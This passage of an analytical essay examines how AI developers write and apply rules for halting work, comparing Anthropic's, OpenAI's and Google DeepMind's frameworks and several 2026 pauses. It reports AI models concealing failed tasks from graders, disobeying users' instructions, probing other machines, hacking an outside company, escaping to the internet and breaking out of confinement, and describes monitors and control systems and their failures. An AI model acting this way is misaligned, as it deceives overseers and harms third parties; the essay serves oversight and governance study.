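The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the managers followed NASA's rules and believed the launch was safe, contrary to the popular story that they knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Over several years, engineers and managers had found damage to the seals, analysed it and accepted it. Each safe return made further damage look more ordinary, a process she calls the normalization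 of deviance. At the teleconference, the engineers were arguing against a position they had helped to build, with evidence that counted as weak in NASA's engineering culture.

If Vaughan is right, more scrupulous managers might not have saved the crew. In her account, schedule and money still mattered, because they shaped what everyone came to see as normal. The invented AI company's chief executive reasoned in a similar way, finding it reassuring that older models had also concealed failed tasks.

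### What the insiders can reply

Developers know more about their own systems than anybody else, so an outsider's estimate may be unbiased but poor. The earlier model can illustrate this tradeoff if we assume that an insider has half the original teams' random error but a constant bias of 1 in favour of every project, while an outsider has twice the original teams' random error and no bias.

| True value of the project | Insider approves | Outsider approves |
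|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 31% |
| +1 | Almost 100% | 69% |

The outsider approves fewer bad projects but also rejects nearly a third of the good ones. Whether that is worth it depends on how much worse a disaster would be than a missed benefit. The two roles can also be combined, with insiders supplying the evidence and people who don't gain from continuing, perhaps an independent committee, weighing it. Insiders may themselves favor caution, as at Thiokol, where the people who knew most about the seals wanted to wait.

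Outsiders have biases too. A critic who has predicted disaster for ten years would be a little embarrassed if a model proved safe, and a testing company earns more if its clients need more tests. Hearing from both sides can help. In the experiment with the buyers' and sellers' agents, the midpoint between the two groups was $13.7 million, close to the experts' $14 million. But both groups had the same number of people and the same documents, whereas a developer usually has far more staff and information than its critics.

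A motive for believing something doesn't make it false. A chief executive's shares in a company don't reveal any flaw in its safety tests. If others can rerun those tests, the results are equally good evidence whoever published them. The motive matters for claims that outsiders have to take on trust, such as that the concealed failures were harmless or that a problem will be fixed before release.

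### What an assessor can ask for

Warning decision-makers about their bias probably won't reduce it. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that people told about the bias expected to find it in their opponents and thought themselves immune. Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. Nine of 26 pairs failed to settle without this exercise, compared with one of 23 with it. The average gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's award fell from about $22,000 to under $5,000. The experiment was small and used business students, but an assessor could easily try the same thing by asking a chief executive to write down the best case for stopping.

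An assessor should also ask the people in charge to record, before a training run begins, how likely they think the model is to turn out dangerous, and why. They already believe in the project by then, so their estimates won't be neutral. But they don't yet know that a rival will launch next month or that investors are waiting for this particular model. If their estimate of the risk later falls from 3 percent to half a percent, they should be able to point to the test results that lowered it. If the only news has been about the rival and the investors, the assessor has good reason to go back to the first figure.

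The assessor should next give the same evidence to several people with no stake in the project, without telling them the company's estimate. Suppose they put the risk at 3 percent and the company puts it at 0.5 percent. The company may know something they don't, so it should show them what its estimate is based on and let them revise theirs. If the gap remains, the assessor can check whether it affects the decision. If the break-even risk is 10 percent, both estimates favour continuing, and the disagreement doesn't need to be resolved yet. If the break-even risk is 1 percent, the company's estimate favours continuing and the outside estimate favours stopping, so the assessor should find out which side has to prove its case if the evidence stays unclear.

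Finally, the assessor can ask what evidence would change the decision. The invented company's head of safety could have said, before ordering her larger test, what rate of concealed failures would lead her to halt the run. If she had said 1 percent, the result of about 1.3 percent would have led her to halt it. If she couldn't name any such rate, the larger test could not help her decide and only gave the company time to finish the run.

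## Writing the stopping rule in advance

A stopping rule is a statement, made before the evidence comes in, of which work will stop and when it may resume. The head of safety would have had the start of one if she had named a 1 percent limit before training began. Frontier developers publish rules like this in their safety frameworks, usually as conditional promises. The company names a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. It describes the safeguards a model with that ability would need, and promises to halt if such a model is developed before those safeguards are ready.

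People who write the rule early don't yet know whose launch it will delay, and the developer would still lose little by stopping. In the earlier example, with a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, the developer's break-even risk rose from 24 percent in the first year to 80 percent in the third. Writing the rule in the first year is an attempt to make the developer act in the third year as it would have acted in the first.

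That works only if breaking the rule also costs something. Call this cost R. It might include employees who resign and officials who stop believing the company's other promises. A developer that has to break its rule in order to continue will do so as long as the risk is below

(G + K − R) / (G + L).

If a company loses 30 by stopping, a rule that it would lose 20 by breaking lowers the break-even risk from 80 to 40 percent. To get back to 24 percent, the loss from breaking the rule, R, would have to be 28, nearly as much as the loss from stopping. But a company that can rewrite its rule the week before it applies never has to break it, and then R is only the embarrassment of being seen to change it. This is why so much of the argument about these rules is over who can change them.

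### What a complete rule contains

Someone assessing a rule can put five questions to it:

- What is the trigger? The answer should include the test, the result that counts, and a date by which somebody has to run the test.
- Who declares that the trigger has been met, and how soon?
- What stops? A rule that blocks only public release leaves the model running inside the company.
- What must be true before work resumes, and what happens if it never becomes true?
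- Who may amend the rule, with how much notice, and does a change apply to a model already in training?

One bad answer can spoil the rest. A precise trigger is little use if the company can move it overnight.

### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other developer had a framework of this kind. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. It described ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to know what models several generations away would need.

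Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version in force from May 2025, described the original policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Because the commitment covered training, it implied that Anthropic would pause development if the safeguards weren't ready. An edition of the policy from this period had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling".

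The promise had some effect. Looking back, Anthropic (2026) credited the ASL-3 requirements with pushing it to develop better classifiers, programs that screen users' messages and the model's answers for help with weapons. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. This is a company's assessment of its own policy, but it is some evidence that a rule can lead a developer to put safeguards in place sooner. It doesn't show that the rule could have stopped a project, because the safeguards were ready at a reasonable cost.

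Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the general commitment. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The more demanding safeguards are in the recommendations, and Anthropic wrote of these that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

An appendix to the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) still contains a duty to delay, which depends on competitors. The duty applies once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past its threshold for automating AI research. If there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, Anthropic will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.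 If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions match theirs. In other cases, it "would strongly consider pausing".

Anthropic replaced the old promise with duties to publish. Every three to six months it must issue a risk report explaining the dangers its models pose and why it thinks the benefits justify them. It also keeps a public roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists one goal, an automated way to find holes in its safeguards, as completed in October, almost three months early. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes another goal, a policy framework on the speed of AI development. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic meets goals like these on time, but missing one doesn't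 stop any work.

| Version | In force from | Changes that bear on stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Original policy, implying a pause if safeguards lag |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Replaces tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model is far enough from a threshold; adds a threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; drops a promise to define the next level's tests ahead of time |
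| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must keep out |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Drops the general commitment; adds risk reports and the roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold; makes clear that Anthropic may pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Lets a trust that helps govern the company request outside reviews of risk reports |
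| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold again |

When Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2, version 3.4 was still the latest.

### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Governments had been slow to regulate. Some of the safeguards that higher levels would need were beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND, for example, had described its top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". And thresholds were much more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were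 still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, defended the change. He argued that the old rule gave the company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could oblige it to stop. He also argued that the policy had always relied on regulation to succeed.

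His first argument fits what is known about biased judgement, and it matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was by February 2026. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like", according to its notes on the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

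Later events are also consistent with Karnofsky's view. On November 10, when a declaration no longer led automatically to a halt, Anthropic told investors that it had met its revised threshold for AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. Anthropic therefore declared early, which is the sort of candour that Karnofsky thought the old rule discouraged. However, a company that is selling shares also has legal reasons to be candid. The declaration triggered Anthropic's plans for closer monitoring and stronger security, and made outside review compulsory for heavily redacted risk reports, but it required no delay unless one of the two situations involving competitors applied. Anthropic said it was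 still evaluating the implications.

The old rule didn't always make Anthropic reluctant. The company says that when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution. It could do this because the safeguards existed. The problem Karnofsky describes arises when they don't exist, which is the only situation in which the old rule would have halted anything.

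Critics on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, replied that people who can change a rule are bound by it only while they agree with it. They also pointed out that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding. Anthropic answers that it always meant the policy to be a living document. It did make the change openly and explain its reasons, more than eight months before it declared the threshold met, which is better than quietly breaking the rule. But the critics are right that the episode makes such promises less valuable. If a company withdraws a commitment when keeping it starts to look harmful to the business, outsiders learn very little from the commitment about what the company will do when stopping would hurt the business.

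In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, took a position between the two. Its staff welcomed the roadmap and risk reports because they make the company more transparent, though both still rely largely on the company's own reporting. They thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that nobody would follow in practice. They worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and thought its overall effect would depend on what Anthropic and its rivals did next.

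Karnofsky's argument about incentives seems correct, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to drop its commitment to halt. The problem was that the company that would lose by stopping also decided whether the trigger had been met. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and given that decision to someone else. This would not have addressed its other concern, that if one company pauses, its rivals can carry on.

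### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a clearer rule for halting development. The framework tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model rated High on any of them needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate at that level.

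The Critical threshold is hard to recognise. For self-improvement, one sign is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other is that, for several months, new generations of models take a fifth as long to develop as they did in 2024. If OpenAI waited for the second sign, it would find out months late that it should have stopped. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

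OpenAI is rewriting this framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November account of the new approach, describes one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, supported by a written argument that the model is safe. This could be an improvement, because the people who want to proceed have to make the case for it. Thiokol's engineers thought the same rule should have applied before the Challenger launch. But reviewers can be lenient, and a fixed halt leaves no room for that, so an assessor should check whether the new text keeps the halt at Critical.

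The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is getting close to one. The company then draws up a response plan, which may, but need not, include putting release or further development on hold. The third version also extended the company's safety reviews to some large-scale internal use, which a rule about public release alone would miss.

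| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI doubles the pace of AI progress, or could replace the company's researchers | A model reaches Critical on any of three dangers | A model nears or reaches a critical capability level |
| Who declares it met | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal group | Internal governance bodies |
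| What stops | Development and release "as needed", in two situations that depend on competitors | Further development | Possibly release or development |
| Condition for resuming | A strong safety argument, parity with competitors' precautions, or loss of the lead, depending on the situation | OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Google DeepMind judges its safeguards adequate |
| Who may amend it | The board, after consulting the trust; no notice period | Company leadership; no notice period | The company; no notice period |

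### How a rule fails, and how that looks from outside

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how hard it is to write a trigger that two people will read the same way. Under version 3.0 of its policy, the threshold would be met once the company decided that a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Readers couldn't tell whether that meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling progress itself. The April version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), specifies progress, which is harder to double. If effective computing power (the chips plus better methods) grows 9-fold in a normal year, it grows 81-fold in a year at double pace.

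In July, Anthropic narrowed the definition again. Progress must now be twice as fast as the company would expect without AI's help, and also twice the fastest sustained pace it has seen without that help. The trend must also seem "likely" to lead to further acceleration, while the April text required only that it "could". If research would otherwise have slowed to half its old speed, and AI tools brought it back up, AI would be doubling the pace of research without meeting the threshold. Anthropic said it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace doesn't suggest, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

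Most of these changes made the trigger harder to meet, but one important change made it easier. Since April, Anthropic has been able to count expected as well as observed acceleration, and its November declaration relied on this. The addition was sensible. The company had told investors a week earlier that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the question with access to confidential data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the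 private version. Whether the models had crossed the threshold depended on that margin of 0.03 and on a definition that was then one week old. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

Nobody else could check the calculation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is also hard to compare with the previous one because it uses new definitions of two thresholds.

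A company can also weaken a rule by choosing the tests late. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had fallen short of its safety policy in the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. It had also replaced the autonomy test specified in the policy with one it thought better. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much less safe. It deserves credit for volunteering the information, but the revised policy lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six and no longer fixed the tests in advance.

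Anthropic had good reasons, since a fixed test goes out of date and a rushed one provides little information. But when a company picks the test after seeing the model, an outsider can't tell whether it chose the most informative test or one the model was likely to pass. A rule can avoid this by letting the company add tests at any time but never remove one during a run.

The timing of an amendment can raise the same suspicion. Anthropic originally promised to define its tests for ASL-4 by the time it had models that needed ASL-3. It dropped that promise on March 31, 2025, and in May it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out the missing step. The article later added that Anthropic's version history didn't highlight the change, though a marked-up copy linked from that page did discuss it. On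 May 14, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard it would activate later that month, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It said the main danger at this level came from many users getting around the safeguards, so theft by a few employees made little difference.

That explanation may well be right, but outsiders can't tell an honest correction from a convenient one, particularly when it takes effect at once. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so the company need not give advance notice. An assessor can compare the date of each change with the test results the company had at the time, and count how many changes made a stop less likely.

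The last fault people notice in a stopping rule is that it has no condition for resuming. Without one, a halt may end when public attention moves on, or executives may refuse to start it because they can't see how it would end. Anthropic's policy has such conditions, but one is unrelated to safety. The duty to delay lapses if a rival catches up, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a much looser promise in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that AI can be built safely, but says that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". He may mean it, but he doesn't say what evidence would change the company's mind, who would decide, or what would allow work to start again. In the same essay, he announced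 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy allowed this pause, but would have required a delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors.

### A specimen rule

The invented company, whose model hid failed tasks from its graders, could have adopted something like this before training began:

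1. Every four weeks, the testing team runs 1,200 test sessions, drawn from a collection that an outside auditor has held since before the run began. The trigger is met if the model conceals a failed task in 12 or more sessions, or if the results are more than a week late.
2. The auditor counts the results and declares within two days whether the trigger has been met. No executive can overrule the auditor.
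3. Within a day of that declaration, the company stops training the model, stops using it internally except to find the fault, and cancels any planned release. Older models stay in service.
4. Work resumes when the company has published an explanation of the fault and the model has stayed below 12 in two fresh sets of 1,200 sessions. If this hasn't happened within 90 days, the company abandons this version and may restart from a copy saved before the behaviour appeared.
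5. The company may tighten the rule at any time. It may loosen the rule only with six months' public notice, and never for a model already in training.

A stopping rule makes fewer mistakes when the test has more sessions. The head of safety's first result was 4 concealed failures in 300 sessions. A rule that halted the run at that count would stop a model whose true rate of concealed failures was 0.5 percent about 7 percent of the time, and would fail to stop a model whose true rate was 2 percent about 15 percent of the time. With a threshold of 12 in 1,200 sessions, the needless halts fall to about 2 percent and the misses to well under 1 percent, so the head of safety was right to want a larger test.

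The rule covers only one kind of danger, and a company could still break it. The company could also train the model to do well on sessions like the auditor's without fixing the behaviour, so the rule requires a published explanation as well as a pass.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of what a halt would cost a large developer. On the figures given earlier, its revenue for July to September was about $5.4 billion higher than in the previous quarter. A 90-day halt under this rule would not affect existing sales. If all the growth depended on new models, a quarter without one would cost about $5.4 billion, and revenue might stay below its previous path for some time afterwards. The true cost is probably lower, because older models also attract new customers.

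Stopping would also leave Anthropic paying rent on idle chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts the company's short-term computing costs at about $5 billion for the quarter and its commitments for future computing at $895.4 billion. Anthropic could use some of the spare chips to serve customers and could negotiate the right to delay some of the rest.

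The company bears these costs only if the halt happens, so when deciding whether to adopt the rule, it should multiply them by the chance of a halt. For a model whose true rate of concealment is 0.5 percent, three rounds of testing carry about a 6 percent chance of a needless halt. The expected loss is therefore around $320 million, or less if the model soon passes its retests, which is a small sum for a company of this size. Once the auditor has counted 12 concealed failures, the company faces the full $5.4 billion, and its executives have a much stronger reason to try to avoid following the rule.

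## Testing the rules against the halts of 2026

Several times in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic faced bad evidence and had to choose between halting valuable work and continuing it. The cases are easier to compare if we ask the same questions of each: what prompted the decision, who made it, what stopped and what continued, how long the halt lasted, what the company had to show before resuming, and what it lost.

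### Two early cases that stopped very little

In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Fortune (2026) described as part of an effort to regain the lead in AI programming. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the company's first model to reach the High level for hacking. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for protections against the model misbehaving while the company's own staff use it heavily. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of omitting these protections and so breaking SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. According to Nolan (2026), it argued that the protections apply only when hacking ability comes "in conjunction with" an ability to work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that second ability.

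OpenAI may have read its own text correctly, but on that reading it could go ahead because nobody had shown the model was autonomous enough to be dangerous. Thiokol's engineers faced the same demand for proof on the night before the Challenger launch. The law also gave OpenAI little financial reason to be cautious, because the possible fines ran to millions of dollars and OpenAI now takes in about $4.5 million an hour.

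In April, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit security flaws, to a small group of organisations. Anthropic had already trained the model and the chosen organisations could use it, so the company gave up only wider sales. A limited release would also suit a developer short of chips, because serving a large model to millions of people takes many chips. An outsider could distinguish caution from a chip shortage by checking whether access widened when new chips arrived or when new safeguards passed their tests.

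### A halt that outsiders learned about afterwards

Some weeks before the July break-in at Hugging Face became public, OpenAI withdrew a model from its own staff and later restored their access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the episode. The company had built the model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited number of staff were using it under supervision. In one session, it published its results on a public website after a user had told it to post them only inside the company. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught behaviour like this, and the company paused access.

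Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that looks at each whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

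Outsiders might have judged some of those misses differently. In one, the model tried unsuccessfully, and for no good reason, to get into other OpenAI employees' machines. OpenAI set the test, marked it and decided that the result was good enough. It has since adjusted the safeguards to interrupt users less often, which may be sensible but is also how safeguards slowly weaken.

The fix was also narrower than the problem, because it covered only staff using the model for their work. The models that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, and OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

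### The argument over "Critical"

The models that broke into Hugging Face were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable unreleased model. Several safety experts told Nolan, whose article appeared within days of the disclosure, that OpenAI's rules seemed to require a halt. The framework rates a model Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

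Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" a match for this definition and asked whether OpenAI disputed it. OpenAI didn't answer, but it told Nolan that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and oversight from its board's safety committee. The founder of the Midas Project also thought the models had crossed the line, though he accepted that the wording left room for doubt, since the flaws they had exploited might not have included the most severe kind.

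Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model that had taken no part in the break-in. It said it had rated earlier models, including Sol, as High. It did not name the unreleased model that Calvin had asked about.

OpenAI deserves credit for how it handled Astra. It reached its conclusion on the evening of August 6, published it the next day, and tightened security without waiting for certainty. It didn't declare that the model had met the threshold until September 1, in *Path to Astra*. Astra was the first model it had placed there. In February, OpenAI had assumed the model lacked an ability because nobody had demonstrated it, whereas in August it assumed the model might well have an ability because it couldn't be ruled out. The August approach is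 much safer, and OpenAI adopted it after one of its models had hacked another company.

The halt was narrower than the phrase "halt further development" suggests. OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements but let some training and testing of the model continue. It could fairly argue that the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified the safeguards. A less careful developer could quickly meet that condition by writing a document. OpenAI went further and required each piece of work to meet the new standard before it restarted.

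This is also the clearest case of a published rule leading to a halt. OpenAI told Axios that it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, which Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described as "required by the company's preparedness framework". A few days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called it possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release Astra, so it was only postponing the gain.

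### The halts of August and September

OpenAI began responding to the break-in before the Astra finding. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then went through the remaining work item by item. On August 18, it also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Its largest planned run and much of the work on Astra stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's report of the announcement (2026).

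In September, a model that was supposed to work from a stored copy of the web reached the live internet and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run the same day. It later extended the pause to all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to any use of them with tools, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports. The company dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. The wider pause was probably shorter than eleven days, since OpenAI decided on it later and announced it only around September 25.

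| OpenAI halt | What set it off | What stopped | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model | Actions that users had forbidden | Staff access to the model | Not disclosed | New safeguards do better on past failures |
| After the break-in | Models under test hacked Hugging Face | Risky runs, then reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks for the reinforcement learning, longer for the largest run | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
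| Astra | OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Astra work below the new security standard | Varied from task to task | Each task meets the standard |
| September | A model in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Eleven days at most | The gap is closed and testers have attacked the system again |

OpenAI made all of these decisions itself. It announced them as a company, so outsiders can't tell who proposed a halt, who argued against it, or whether the board had to step in. The company also decided when it had met its own conditions. In September it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, and it resumed within about a week.

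That restart may still have rested on serious testing. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company set its strongest models to attack its own defences. The models found new paths to the internet, broke out of machines that were supposed to confine them, and communicated between tasks that should have been separate. If OpenAI discovered and repaired these faults before October 1, the halt was worthwhile whatever its motive. According to TechSpot, OpenAI also permanently abandoned training of the model involved and planned a fresh run in its place.

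OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company also describes its pause as a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI made that claim while asking other developers to accept common rules, so it had a reason to emphasise the disadvantage.

OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half, or about $3.3 billion, in the quarter that contained the August and September halts. If all growth depends on new models, as the earlier estimate for Anthropic also assumed, and the halts delayed new models by 25 days, quarterly revenue would run about $900 million lower until it caught up. This is a rough upper estimate, and the real loss is probably much smaller, partly because a good deal of research continued. Investors were meanwhile preparing to value the company at $1.25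 trillion. OpenAI has therefore shown that it will risk hundreds of millions of dollars by stopping, but it has not had to choose between a halt and its next round of funding.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

The automatic shutdown had failed in September, and OpenAI replaced it with a central system called Control Room. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) explains how it works. Whenever a research job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks that the job still has permission. A person or an automated monitor can halt the job by withdrawing its permission, and the software then rejects the next request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software stores permissions briefly before checking them again. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, every job that depends on it loses permission until the system is working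 again. Control Room already covers all research on frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other work.

With a working Control Room and a prompt decision, the September run could have ended within 20 minutes of the model's escape instead of nearly three hours after it. The system may also make people more willing to stop a run. A developer loses little by pausing one job for an hour, so an engineer can do it on weak evidence and apologise later if the alarm was false. But the system doesn't reduce what the developer would lose by shelving a model for six months.

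OpenAI's new reviews rely on safety cases, which are written arguments that a model is safe. On September 28, while the halt was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration. By November, according to its account of how it manages frontier risk, OpenAI had made them part of the process. Frontier training now has no live connection to the internet.

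The September run already had a safety case of some sort, which by OpenAI's account assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring did raise an alert, but the assumption about the internet was false. Writing that assumption down made the failure easy to identify, but the run didn't end when the assumption failed. An assessor could ask a developer to list the assumptions in each safety case and say which ones would automatically halt the run if they turned out to be wrong.

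Monitoring may be the most expensive reform. It adds about 20 percent to the computing used by the monitored work, though this varies a lot between tasks. Over a year, that equals about ten weeks of the work's computing. Monitoring could therefore cost OpenAI more than the August and September halts together, particularly since chips freed by a halt can be used for other work. A developer that keeps up this spending for years gives better evidence of its priorities than one that pauses for two weeks. The developer could also cut the spending without outsiders noticing, so an auditor should ask for the overhead percentage every quarter.

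### Other reasons to stop

A company can halt work for reasons unrelated to danger, and such a halt is weak evidence of how it will act next time.

A need for chips is the simplest of these explanations. Frontier developers never have enough of them, and pausing a training run frees thousands for paying customers. But if OpenAI had been rationing chips, it would have paused whatever used the most. It mostly chose what to pause by what the models could reach and how well it had secured them. It also moved safety research into the new environments first and took on a large new computing load. The hold on its largest planned run fits either explanation. OpenAI's internal records of where the idle chips went would help settle the matter, as would any plan from before the break-in to delay that run.

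Publicity looks more plausible for September. OpenAI announced the wider halt only hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. Politicians were already pressing developers to slow down. The company had stopped the run that reached the internet days earlier, before the public knew about it, but the order to pause everything else has no published time. If executives gave that order before they knew the government story was coming out, publicity can't explain it. The withdrawal of the long-running model counts against this explanation too, because OpenAI stopped that work when nobody outside was watching. (It does choose which of its halts to describe, and may prefer the ones that went well.)

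OpenAI may also have wanted to keep its researchers. Some senior safety staff had left, and a pause could reassure others who were thinking of leaving. But a pause also delays the work of people who joined to build powerful models, and delays when they can sell their shares. If most of the staff opposed a halt, that would be strong evidence that retention wasn't the reason for it. Meeting minutes or a confidential survey of employees could show whether anybody had threatened to resign before the halt.

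Legal exposure could also explain the halts. After July, anyone harmed by a similar break-in could argue that OpenAI had known the danger and continued anyway. California did not sue until November, after these halts were over, but a competent lawyer could have foreseen such a case. If this explanation is right, a company will halt when its models threaten people who could sue. Every halt in the table followed an incident outside the company's own systems or a finding that one was possible, so the explanation is hard to dismiss. To rule it out, an observer would need to see OpenAI stop valuable work over a danger with no obvious plaintiff, such as the invented company's model, which concealed failed tasks from its graders and harmed nobody.

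A halt that lawyers recommend still protects the public. The motive matters because outsiders can use it to predict the next halt. If OpenAI stops for fear of lawsuits, it will probably stop only for the dangers that courts understand. If it stops for good publicity, it will be less willing to stop when the press loses interest.

All four explanations predict a different end to a halt than concern for safety does. A company worried about danger will extend the halt when a test goes badly, even if its chips have arrived and press attention has faded. OpenAI could let outsiders check this by publishing its failed attempts to restart along with the successful one.

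### How much the halts prove

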